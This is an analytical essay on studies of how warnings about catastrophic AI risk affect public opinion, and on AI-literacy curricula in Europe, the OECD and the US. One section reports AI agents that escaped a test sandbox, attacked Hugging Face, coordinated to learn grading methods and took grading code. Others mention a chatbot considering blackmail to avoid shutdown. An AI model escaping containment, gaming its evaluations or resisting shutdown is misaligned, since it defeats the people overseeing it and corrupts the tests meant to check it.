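In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether human-like descriptions of AI change readers' opinions. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference among the 718 participants.

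Another 97 people read extracts from three articles about catastrophic AI risk, one of which compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 to 1 for AI's effect on society and 37 to 1 for safety testing. Opinions about AI's effect on society therefore almost certainly changed, though not necessarily by much. The result for losing control of AI was inconclusive.

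Hou and colleagues did not compare these 97 people with a group who read something else, so the result has the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after survey. The questions about safety testing were also different before and after the reading, and everyone answered them in the same order. If the later questions tended to draw more doubtful answers, that could explain part of the change.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections, and took audience questions. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.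 Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it.

Most of the change came from newcomers. The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and the rest did not change them. Field also found little change among AI experts, who were only slightly more concerned after reading articles about AI safety, a difference that could have been due to chance. Warnings may work mostly on people who have not heard them before, in which case the same headlines would have less effect now than they did in 2024.

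The Harvard figures probably exaggerate the effect. The audience of about 180 had chosen to come, and 40 of them answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were less likely to answer the second survey, the average would rise without anyone changing their mind. Soares and Kestin wrote the analysis, so the speaker helped evaluate his own talk.

Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Greater confidence is weak evidence of learning when experts disagree about the question. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median estimate of 5%. Someone who leaves a talk more confident in an estimate ten times as high may not have learned how much experts disagree.

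Some advocates ask people whether a text has changed their minds. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of participants said a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. But people are poor judges of how much their views have changed, and many will say out of politeness that an article they have just read made a difference.

### Fear, hope and support for rules

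For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles on catastrophic AI risk, or none. The first article described only the dangers, the second stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the risk from 1 to 7.

The frightening article raised these ratings most. Its readers were more likely than people who had read nothing to give the highest rating (9% compared with 2%) and only a third as likely to give the lowest. The mixed article had a smaller effect, and the hopeful one had the smallest.

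All three articles, however, increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them could have been due to chance. The hopeful article raised support at least as much as the frightening one, apparently because its readers found it more credible and were more likely to think regulation would work. This fits Witte's view that a warning needs a remedy people believe in. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

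The student wrote only one article for each mood, so any other difference between the three articles could have produced these results. The student also acknowledges testing too many things without firm hypotheses. But the trial measured fear, belief in the remedy and support for a law separately, which few others have done.

In a larger American trial, reading about AI's risks changed people's expectations of AI more than their support for regulating it. In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University gave about 3,000 people a definition of AI, and gave some of them a mock news article of just over 400 words as well. On a seven-point scale, an article about the risks made people's expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, education and daily life more negative by 0.80 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. An article about the benefits improved expectations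 by 0.40 points but did not reduce support for regulation.

As a side effect, readers of the warning also had 0.22 points less faith that science solves problems. This should worry campaigners who want people to listen to scientists about AI, though the drop is small and may not have outlasted the survey. The trial also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but could not apply this rule to the comparison group, so the remaining readers may have been more attentive than that group.

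### What would make people act?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

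Jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and older people. Extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The ranking is fairly reliable for these 18 messages, since participants saw each one about 3,500 times. But forcing people to choose can make a small difference look large. Suppose 6% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 5% after reading about extinction. If everyone could sense this difference, they would choose the jobs message every time, and extinction would come last despite being nearly as useful. The method also relies on people knowing what would make them act, and nobody in the study had to act.

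Three messages are a small sample of what campaigners could say about extinction, and better-written ones might have done better. Wording made a large difference in the mental health theme, which would have been about average without one very unpopular message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real. The team came from campaign and communications organisations, including the Seismic Foundation, which works on public attitudes to AI risk. They were looking for a way to win stronger rules against catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last, though they did have an interest in showing that message testing is valuable.

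*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, describes a randomised trial of the same question in Britain. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. On the resulting index, environmental damage scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines all the harms, so it doesn't show whether extinction produced fewer signatures.

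The two studies agree about extinction but not about jobs. Jobs may have come first in the American study partly because the team did not include an environmental message. Some participants in the team's focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a reason to contact a politician.

In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. When a company raises their electricity bills, residents know whom to be angry with and which council meeting to attend. It is harder to know whom to be angry with about a disaster that nobody intends and that may never happen. But the researchers did not assign people to be angry, so people who are ready to act may have been angrier to begin with.

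The post also compares the roughly 300 people who attended a London protest about extinction with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest, and a few hundred neighbours have a realistic chance of blocking a data centre.

Messages about extinction may do badly partly because they have no identifiable victim. For *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about biased facial recognition, a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon. One version of each story followed a single victim and the other gave statistics about the problem. Every story raised concern about AI, but the stories about individuals raised it more, apparently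 because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, although no such attack had happened.

A vivid story can make people worry about something improbable as easily as something likely. One reader of Ward's results objected that raising concern is a good goal only if people come to understand something true. The researchers noted that the television series *Chernobyl* may have gone too far about nuclear power, and they took no position on whether more concern was desirable.

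### Why the results seem to disagree

These researchers measured different outcomes, and their findings could all be true of one person. Suppose an article triples a woman's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, from 1% to 3%. She already wanted the government to test AI systems, so her answer about testing doesn't change. When a researcher asks what would make her call her representative, she thinks of her son, who spends his evenings talking to a chatbot.

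Support for rules is already so high that messages have little room to raise it. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters, mandatory safety standards beat every alternative. The institute campaigns for such standards and wrote the questions, but other surveys also found strong support. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulations. People chose regulations that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when people rated each one separately.

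People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly. This is a correlation, so it does not show that frightening people would change their preference. Perceived risk may matter more for a proposal that still divides people, such as a pause, than for one that most people already support.

Party campaigners measure whether a message increases support for their party. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) pools in-survey experiments with more than 1,000 political videos, each scored by how much it increased support for Democrats. Populist videos about AI did better than videos on other topics. Its example warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises replacement jobs, health care and protection from losing one's home. The video pairs a threat with a remedy, but it also presents an extreme forecast as established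 fact. A message that wins votes for one party may also make AI a more partisan issue.

None of these trials included a follow-up survey weeks later, unlike the 2024 trial of statements about AI and jobs, where the effects on policy views had gone by the follow-up. The effects of a longer warning might last longer, but until someone tests this, it is safest to treat all these results as first reactions.

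### A real incident makes the danger plausible

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, not to steal the answers.

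OpenAI said, in a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, that five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed test settings and obtained private grading code. It called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued OpenAI the same month, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

That summer, a firm called Engagious tested messages about AI risk in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about what they were hearing. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risk because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal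 dial tests* (2026).

For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed real. Several compared the incident to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

When an executive warns that a technology could kill everyone but keeps building it, people have a reason to doubt the warning. They can judge the break-in without trusting him. It is also a specific, recent example, which extinction messages usually lack.

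Other differences between the two rounds could also explain the change. Different people took part, and the firm rewrote other parts of the script. It dropped the claim that AI makes people stupid, which had not worked, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Engagious does not give the number of participants or say who paid for the work. Its July participants already supported all six of its proposed policies, including government testing and a way to shut systems down in a crisis, whether or not they believed in catastrophic risk.

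The incident is also easy to overstate. It shows that AI agents can escape a test and attack another company's computers without anyone telling them to, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone. A teacher who uses it should distinguish what was documented from what people infer from it. Swedish alarm after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl soon faded, so the horror of the August participants may not last either.

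### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying in a post that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that better-known people had said much the same before. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million.

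Politicians from both American parties responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, who usually votes with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Several of Coxon's colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

The message was hardly new, so something else must explain the difference in attention. Lichtenberg suggests two causes. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so by September many people were already angry with AI companies. The attention may also have grown through what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more believable because they keep coming across it, then repeat it, so that others come across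 it more often. A cascade can spread true or false claims, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

The Hugging Face break-in two months earlier is another likely cause. The speaker may also have mattered, because Coxon had given up a job at the company he was criticising and so was less likely than a chief executive to have a hidden commercial motive. But Leike and Sharma had also resigned, and their posts reached far fewer people, so this can't be the main reason.

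A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen. No survey compared people who saw Coxon's post with similar people who did not, so its effect on belief is unknown. But the post clearly led politicians to talk about extinction, which open letters had rarely done as quickly over the years.

### Paying for attention

Campaign groups have reached large audiences by paying for videos on established YouTube channels. ControlAI, a British organisation that wants to prevent superintelligent AI, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, has funded 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside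 a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. An eight-week fellowship in California supports creators who agree to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society.

As with sponsored school lessons, viewers may not notice or remember who paid for a video. If opponents point it out, the sponsorship may hurt the whole cause. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, already blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Companies and investors are also spending heavily through political committees that oppose many restrictions on AI.

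Sponsored creators do not always share the sponsor's view. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, says he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. That may make him more credible, since viewers can see that he is not just repeating the sponsor's message.

Online competition also rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The new title shifted the emphasis from the main result to the most shocking one. Internet safety teachers made a similar mistake when they built lessons around rare abductions. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives view counts for these videos, but view counts don't measure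 what people believed after watching.

### Fatigue and despair

Campaigners worry that people will tire of warnings about extinction or become too hopeless to act. The evidence for fatigue is inconsistent. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, write that such concern held steady at around 60% in various polls. The figures may come from differently worded questions. Neither figure could show that repeated warnings reduced concern, because much else about AI changed over those years.

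Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people defend themselves against reminders of their own death by avoiding the subject. They admit that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. Tannenbaum's review of fear appeals does not support the argument either, since messages that mentioned death were no less effective than others. In the Oxford trial, people who read the frightening article were slightly more likely than the comparison group to say they would read more about AI risk and talk about it. This is the opposite of avoidance, though the trial measured only intentions, minutes after reading.

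The trials described here did not measure whether warnings cause fatigue or despair, so both remain possible. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to send some people weekly warnings for several months and others a single warning. To measure despair, they would have to ask participants whether they still make plans and believe that anyone can reduce the danger.

### Does apocalyptic language lead to violence?

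In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. The suspect had told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. A Substack account in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares co-wrote. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the inflammatory language of "doomers".

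Abrams (2026), who studies extremism at George Washington University, makes a more careful version of the argument in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. Abrams argues that people who think the end is near will accept greater risks and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. The Islamic State and some white supremacists have used apocalyptic ideas in this way. Abrams points to the Zizians, a small group whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and violence as a way to stop it. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths.

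The argument is plausible, since someone who expects everyone to die could persuade himself that almost anything is justified. But these cases include only people who turned violent, with no comparison group of people who heard the same warnings and did not. In a 2022 poll that Abrams cites, nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times. Very few of them attack anyone, so the belief alone cannot be enough to make someone violent. Some people may also become violent first and look for an apocalyptic cause afterwards.

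Experiments cannot settle whether warnings about AI risk lead to attacks. If 50 million people saw a warning and it raised each person's chance of committing an attack by one in 50 million, it would cause one attack on average. A trial with 5,000 participants would have almost no chance of detecting this. Finding no effect in trials therefore does not rule out the danger, and a single attack would not prove that a warning caused it.

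In this dispute, OpenAI benefits if people associate its critics with a firebomb, and campaigners have reason to deny any connection. Company leaders have also used apocalyptic language. Abrams quotes Elon Musk calling AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and wants executives to be open about the dangers without sounding apocalyptic. That is difficult for anyone who believes extinction is likely, because an honest account of that belief will sound apocalyptic even if stated calmly.

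Someone who hears that a few executives will soon kill everyone, and that no law can stop them, has a reason to consider force. A speaker can give listeners something lawful to do by following the warning with a description of a bill before Congress and a way to support it. Nobody has tested whether this prevents violence. But in the Oxford trial, readers of the more hopeful article supported regulation at least as strongly as readers of the frightening one, so a speaker has little reason to leave out the lawful option.

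## How AI differs, and what schools now teach about it

Nearly all participants in those trials were adults. The evidence about teaching children comes mostly from lessons on other dangers, and it predicts the effects of AI lessons only if AI resembles those dangers in relevant ways.

### Four famous cases

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways, and found none of them a perfect analogue. The technologies differ in how dangerous they are, how much people agree about the danger, and whether governments can control something physical, such as uranium.

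Famous cases are a poor basis for prediction. People remember *Protect and Survive* because it failed in public, while historians have little to write about a leaflet that calmly informed its readers. In the 1970s many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays after chemists warned that the propellants damaged the ozone layer, and in 1978 the US government banned most uses of those propellants. Including more cases like this would probably make public education look more successful.

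Four cases are also very few. If a pattern held for only half of all technologies, four picked at random would still all show it about 6% of the time. The experiments are more reliable guides. A trial of a two-sided message compares people who differ only in what they heard, so its result depends less on whether AI resembles nuclear technology.

AI also poses several dangers, which need not all resemble the same past case. Vermeer suggests that governments treat AI like nuclear technology if it could do broad harm and takes great resources to build, and more like the internet if it poses little risk. Teachers could sort their material in a similar way. A lesson on voice cloning has more in common with internet safety, and one on losing control of AI with the nuclear war courses.

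### Differences that could break a prediction

Most teenagers can use a chatbot at home, whereas the pupils in Burnaby had no such direct contact with nuclear missiles. *Your AILit Framework is Here!*, an article Rostan drafted with AI agents, cites surveys in which 88% of Europeans aged 13 to 15 used AI tools at least several times a week. It does not name the surveys, so the exact figure is uncertain.

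Pupils ignore a rule when they see others break it without coming to harm. This was the main finding about internet safety, and it applies more strongly to AI because pupils use it daily. Nurenberg (2026), a high school English teacher, makes the same comparison with drug education in *‘Just Say No’ Didn’t Keep Teens Off Drugs*. He argues that teachers cannot police AI use and should have pupils examine the tools in class.

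Pupils can also check some of what they hear about AI. A child who learns that chatbots invent facts may catch one doing it the same day, whereas a Japanese child could not test whether a reactor would survive a tsunami. But using a product teaches people little about the dangers of making it. Families used nuclear electricity for years without learning how a reactor overheats. A pupil whose chatbot is polite and helpful may even conclude, without good reason, that developers can control much more capable systems.

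AI also changes faster than textbooks do. Arold found that lessons on evolution still influenced people's beliefs in adulthood, which is good if the lesson stays true. But students who learn that AI cannot do something could go on believing it after AI can, as happened to the students who learned in 1949 that the Soviet Union could not soon mass-produce atomic bombs. A single event could also disprove the lesson, as with the Japanese school readers. Explanations of how developers train a model should stay accurate longer than lists of its weaknesses.

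Experts disagree about AI risk, which weakens the case for copying climate lessons. Van der Linden's message worked by telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree, and nobody can truthfully say anything similar about the chance of an AI catastrophe. American science teachers who gave equal weight to human and natural causes of recent warming misled their pupils, but a teacher who presents two serious views on whether people will lose control of AI describes the dispute accurately. The findings on two-sided messages therefore matter more for AI than for the climate. A two-sided lesson on AI may have worked if it leaves pupils less certain than they were before.

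The last difference is that the makers of AI warn people about it. The nuclear and coal industries paid for lessons that played down their risks or left them out, whereas the heads of several AI companies have said that their technology could cause human extinction. This makes it less safe to assume that industry lessons will hide the danger. People usually find a speaker more believable when he speaks against his own interest, but the executives' warnings did not move conservatives in the July 2026 focus groups. They may have doubted that the warnings were against the executives' interest.

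### The European Commission and OECD framework

On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a guide to what pupils in primary and secondary schools should know about AI. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* describes the guide as a common reference for teachers and policymakers. The guide does not require any country to teach anything. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on a draft, according to *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026). The final version emphasises pupils' wellbeing more and treats a decision not to use AI as a responsible choice.

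The AILit Framework, as its authors call it, lists 19 competences, each with sample lessons at three levels of difficulty. Sorted by their main subject, which is sometimes a matter of judgement, they divide like this:

| Main subject | Competences | Example of a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI, checking its output and deciding when to use it | 8 | Pupils plan a tourist's visit to their town and check the restaurants an AI system recommends |
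| Effects on people and society | 6 | Pupils search screenshots of chatbots for features that may keep users talking, such as flattery |
| How AI systems work, and how to test or improve them | 5 | Pupils vote for a class pet, then see how the result changes when more people vote |
| Loss of control or extinction | 0 | None |

The second group covers bias, privacy, false information, copyright and energy use. The sample lesson that comes closest to covering loss of control has pupils watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when a person should override the machine. A teacher of older pupils could easily go on to discuss systems that resist being overridden.

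There are good reasons to leave extinction out of lessons for young children. Even Tony Wagner, who campaigned for nuclear education, wanted teachers to wait until pupils were 12 or 13 to teach them about nuclear weapons. Leaving extinction out is harder to defend for 17-year-olds, who will hear about it anyway. Lumsdaine and Janis's experiment suggests that people who have heard only one side of an argument are easily swayed when they hear the other. A pupil whose school never mentions catastrophic risk may first hear of it from a campaigner, or from someone who ridicules it.

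The lessons give pupils plenty of practice, which the early internet safety programmes lacked, but some of the content looks weaker. Pupils are supposed to learn that phrases such as "AI thinks" shape people's understanding, but Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording made little or no difference to adults' opinions of AI. The framework also states flatly that AI "lacks emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context and originality". Philosophers can defend that statement by defining its terms narrowly, but a pupil who has just watched an AI system find the flaw in her argument will probably read them in the ordinary sense and decide that the lesson is out of date.

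### The PISA test

Schools pay attention to what governments measure, and in 2029 the OECD plans to measure AI literacy in PISA, its survey comparing the abilities of 15-year-olds around the world. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run the next round, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. A field trial is planned for 2028 and the main survey for 2029, according to The Educator's *World’s biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy*.

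A first draft of the plan for the new test, in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), treats AI literacy together with the ability to judge news and other media. Its section on risks covers addictive games and feeds, letting a machine do one's thinking, scams, deepfakes, attempts to influence elections and the growing power of platform companies, but it does not include loss of control.

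In the draft's example task, pupils receive instructions through a chat tool, read a news story in a browser, and type their own search terms to investigate it. This is a better test than i-SAFE's main scale, on which pupils rated their own knowledge. The draft also suggests asking who benefits from a message, "including AI companies". Pupils could have asked the same question about the coal lessons of 2011.

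PISA will show how well pupils in different countries handle such tasks, but not which lessons helped them, because the countries differ in many other ways. The long preparation is also awkward for this subject, because the draft was written three years before most pupils will sit the test and its writers had to guess which tools those pupils would be using.

### The American programme

President Trump began the American programme in April 2025 with an executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (White House, 2025). The programme aims to teach pupils to use AI, prepare them for work and keep the United States ahead in the technology. The order calls for "critical thinking skills" but does not mention bias, fraud, harm to children or any larger danger.

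The order's best-known product is a national competition, the Presidential AI Challenge. The White House's *Presidential AI Challenge Guidebook for Participation* (2025) states the competition's goal as maintaining "America's global dominance" in AI. Pupils study, develop or use an AI tool to address a problem in their community, according to the official page, *Presidential AI Challenge*. *White House Official Calls for Demystifying AI for Young Americans*, by the news agency IANS (2026), reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, mentioned projects on crime-fighting, local government and hazardous chemicals at the awards ceremony in June 2026. The competition drew more than 2,500 projects.

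The White House (2026) counted over 20,000 participants in the competition, or roughly one for every 2,500 of the about 50 million pupils in American public schools. Many participants probably already liked computers. The competition must have had very little effect so far on what the average American child knows about AI.

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. *Melania Trump details "super intelligence" initiative for American students* (Giella, 2026) reports that the second competition is called the Presidential Super Intelligence Challenge, and that schools can earn a "First Lady Seal of SI Readiness" for completing a series of tasks. The first lady has also told people to be vigilant and not to believe everything AI systems produce, so the programme's leaders do not present AI as faultless.

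The new name could make warnings harder to understand. Researchers and campaigners use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any person. The order applies "super intelligence" to everything American law already defined as AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes recommendations towards goals people have set, such as a program that suggests films. A pupil whose school has a seal for "SI readiness" may be confused to hear that superintelligence could kill everyone, or may think the warning is about ordinary software. Pollsters who ask Americans about superintelligence will have the same problem.

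Kahan's account suggests that some families will also judge lessons by whose name is on them, and this competition is closely identified with one president and his wife.

### Two teachers who ask pupils to judge AI

Individual teachers have gone further than the official programmes. *The Lesson of A.I. Literacy Class* (Singer, 2026) describes an optional course that Washington Park High School in Newark, New Jersey, started in February 2026 for pupils in their last year. Mike Taubman, who designed it with the history teacher Scott Kern, compares it to preparing for a driving test. Pupils learn to use AI tools, study how they work, set rules for their own use, and decide what the laws on AI should be.

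In the first session, pupils compared times they had scrolled through whatever an algorithm showed them with times they had chosen for themselves. One pupil said he had taken charge by asking a chatbot to check his mathematics homework. Another realised that she gave up control when she let Spotify pick her music. They also argued about who deserves credit for a film scene made with AI.

The part about laws is unusual because it treats pupils as future voters as well as users. Kern and Taubman admit that their comparison with driving has limits, because cars have seat belts and airbags. Until chatbots have similar safeguards, pupils will find it hard to make informed decisions about the risks. Only 18 of the school's roughly 900 pupils signed up, and one of them told Singer that she already felt empowered. That is encouraging, but i-SAFE's pupils also felt better informed and did not change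 their behaviour.

Nurenberg's English lessons are mostly about AI's present harms and weaknesses. His pupils look for mistakes in a chatbot's summary of a novel, write arguments against its interpretation, and compare its essays with human ones. When a chatbot joins their discussions, they soon tire of its repetition and flattery. They also reword a question about abortion to see whether the slant of the answer changes.

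Nurenberg writes that his pupils have lost their awe of AI, although he has no comparison class and they may have noticed what he hoped to hear. He worries that some will become cynical and stop believing they can find the truth. Parents might object to other parts of the course. Pupils study what he calls the "antidemocratic, anti-humanist politics" of AI's promoters, among them Sam Altman and the investor Peter Thiel, and Nurenberg protests against data centres in his own time. Ryerson made much the same objection to *Choices*, that its authors' politics had shaped the lessons.

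### A lesson about extinction

Lessons on catastrophic risk exist, but they come from individual teachers. One example, Michaelsen's *Lesson Plan*, starts with a Guardian article in which the physicist Max Tegmark calls on AI companies to calculate the chance that their systems will escape human control. The article compares this with the calculations physicists made in 1945, before the first nuclear test, to find out whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

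Pupils mark the article's ethical dilemmas, its historical comparisons and the phrases that create urgency or doubt. They then discuss whether anyone can put a meaningful number on the risk, whether governments should require companies to assess it, and whether the media are informing people or alarming them unduly. Finally, they write an essay, with at least one counterargument, on either whether the law should require companies to publish their risk estimates or whether the fear of losing control is justified.

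This is much closer to a two-sided lesson than *Choices* was, and pupils analyse how a text tries to frighten them as well as being exposed to its fear appeal. They also consider possible remedies, such as international agreements and compulsory risk assessments.

The reading list is less balanced than the questions. Besides the Guardian article, it includes another report on the same appeal, a summary of Tegmark's work and a general collection of AI news. None of the named articles is by a sceptic, so pupils have to find the best case against Tegmark or work it out themselves. Some pupils may object to the omission, as Hovland's soldiers did.

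The article's comparison with 1945 also needs more explanation. The scientists had concluded that a runaway reaction was practically impossible, but the article's opening makes them sound reckless by saying that they worked out the odds and "then went ahead anyway". They could calculate the risk because they understood the physics, whereas nobody has an equally reliable theory of how a very capable AI system would behave. Explaining this difference would give pupils a better idea of why the experts disagree. Michaelsen reports no test of what pupils learned or how they felt afterwards.

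### People who know less about AI are keener to use it

People who understand AI least may be the most receptive to it, which is the opposite of what the deficit model predicts for new technologies. Based on comparisons between countries and a series of studies, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in 2025 that people who scored lower on AI literacy were usually more receptive to AI. For example, American students who understood AI less were more likely to say they used it for their assignments.

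These people tended to think AI less capable and less ethical than others did, and to be more afraid of its effect on humanity, so a higher opinion of AI doesn't explain the difference. But they were more likely to see it as magical. Tully and her colleagues found that people who don't know how AI works are more likely to feel awe when it does something that seems to require a human mind, such as writing a poem. The pattern did not hold for tasks that seem less human, such as analysing test results.

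These findings are mostly correlations. Tully's team measured how much people knew about AI but did not teach them anything, so some other difference between the groups could explain part of the result. The result still casts doubt on an assumption behind the American programme. Kratsios called AI a "magical technology" that "needs to be demystified", and expected demystifying it to help more people benefit from it. If Tully's team is right, pupils who learn how AI works may use it less, at least for writing and other creative work, and may also become less afraid of it. Measuring only their fear would then suggest that the lesson had promoted AI, while measuring only their use would suggest that it had put them off.

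### A short warning about persuasion

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) provides better evidence about cause. In two randomised trials, 3,208 Americans gave their opinion on a political question and then discussed it with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds. Beforehand, some read a few sentences warning that chatbots make unintentional errors, but that people can also instruct them to persuade, in which case the chatbots may present only one side.

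In the first trial, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 subjects with xAI's Grok 4.5. Without a warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale towards the chatbot's position. The warning reduced the movement by 48%, with a likely range of 37% to 60%. With a reduction of that size, someone who would have moved from 30 to 38 would instead move to about 34.

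The effect looks smaller when Orchinik and Rand pool the results in points. By that measure, the warning prevented a shift of about two points, not four, probably because the first trial counted for more and its chatbot had changed people's minds less. In the second trial, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this protected them no better than the general warning did.

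A warning like this could easily backfire by making people distrust everything a chatbot says, much as measures against false news made people doubt some true stories. Orchinik and Rand asked participants how much they trusted AI in general and found a drop of 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because every chatbot in the trials was trying to persuade, so the warning was always accurate. To find out whether people had become more discerning or just more stubborn, researchers would also have to pair some of them with a chatbot that gave honest, balanced information.

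The participants were adults who read the warning immediately before the conversation and answered questions immediately after it. A school lesson has to work months later, without an on-screen reminder. Even so, the result compares well with those from internet safety evaluations. People resisted actual attempts to change their minds, and in the first trial the researchers also recorded which of two charities they chose to give $100 to. It may have helped that the warning described a danger participants were about to face, and that they could protect themselves simply by reading more critically.

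### Who pays for the lessons

Trump's order told federal agencies to seek partnerships with "leading AI industry organizations" to develop online lessons, and to use "industry commitments" to help pay for them. By the end of June 2025 more than 60 companies and other organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed a White House pledge to provide money, materials or training.

AI companies also pay for teachers' training. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union, announced a $23 million academy for AI instruction. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million in money and services, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years, so the $23 million comes to less than $60 per teacher. Even the European framework has a link to the industry, since large donors to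 CodeAI (formerly Code.org), the American charity that helped to develop it, have included Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

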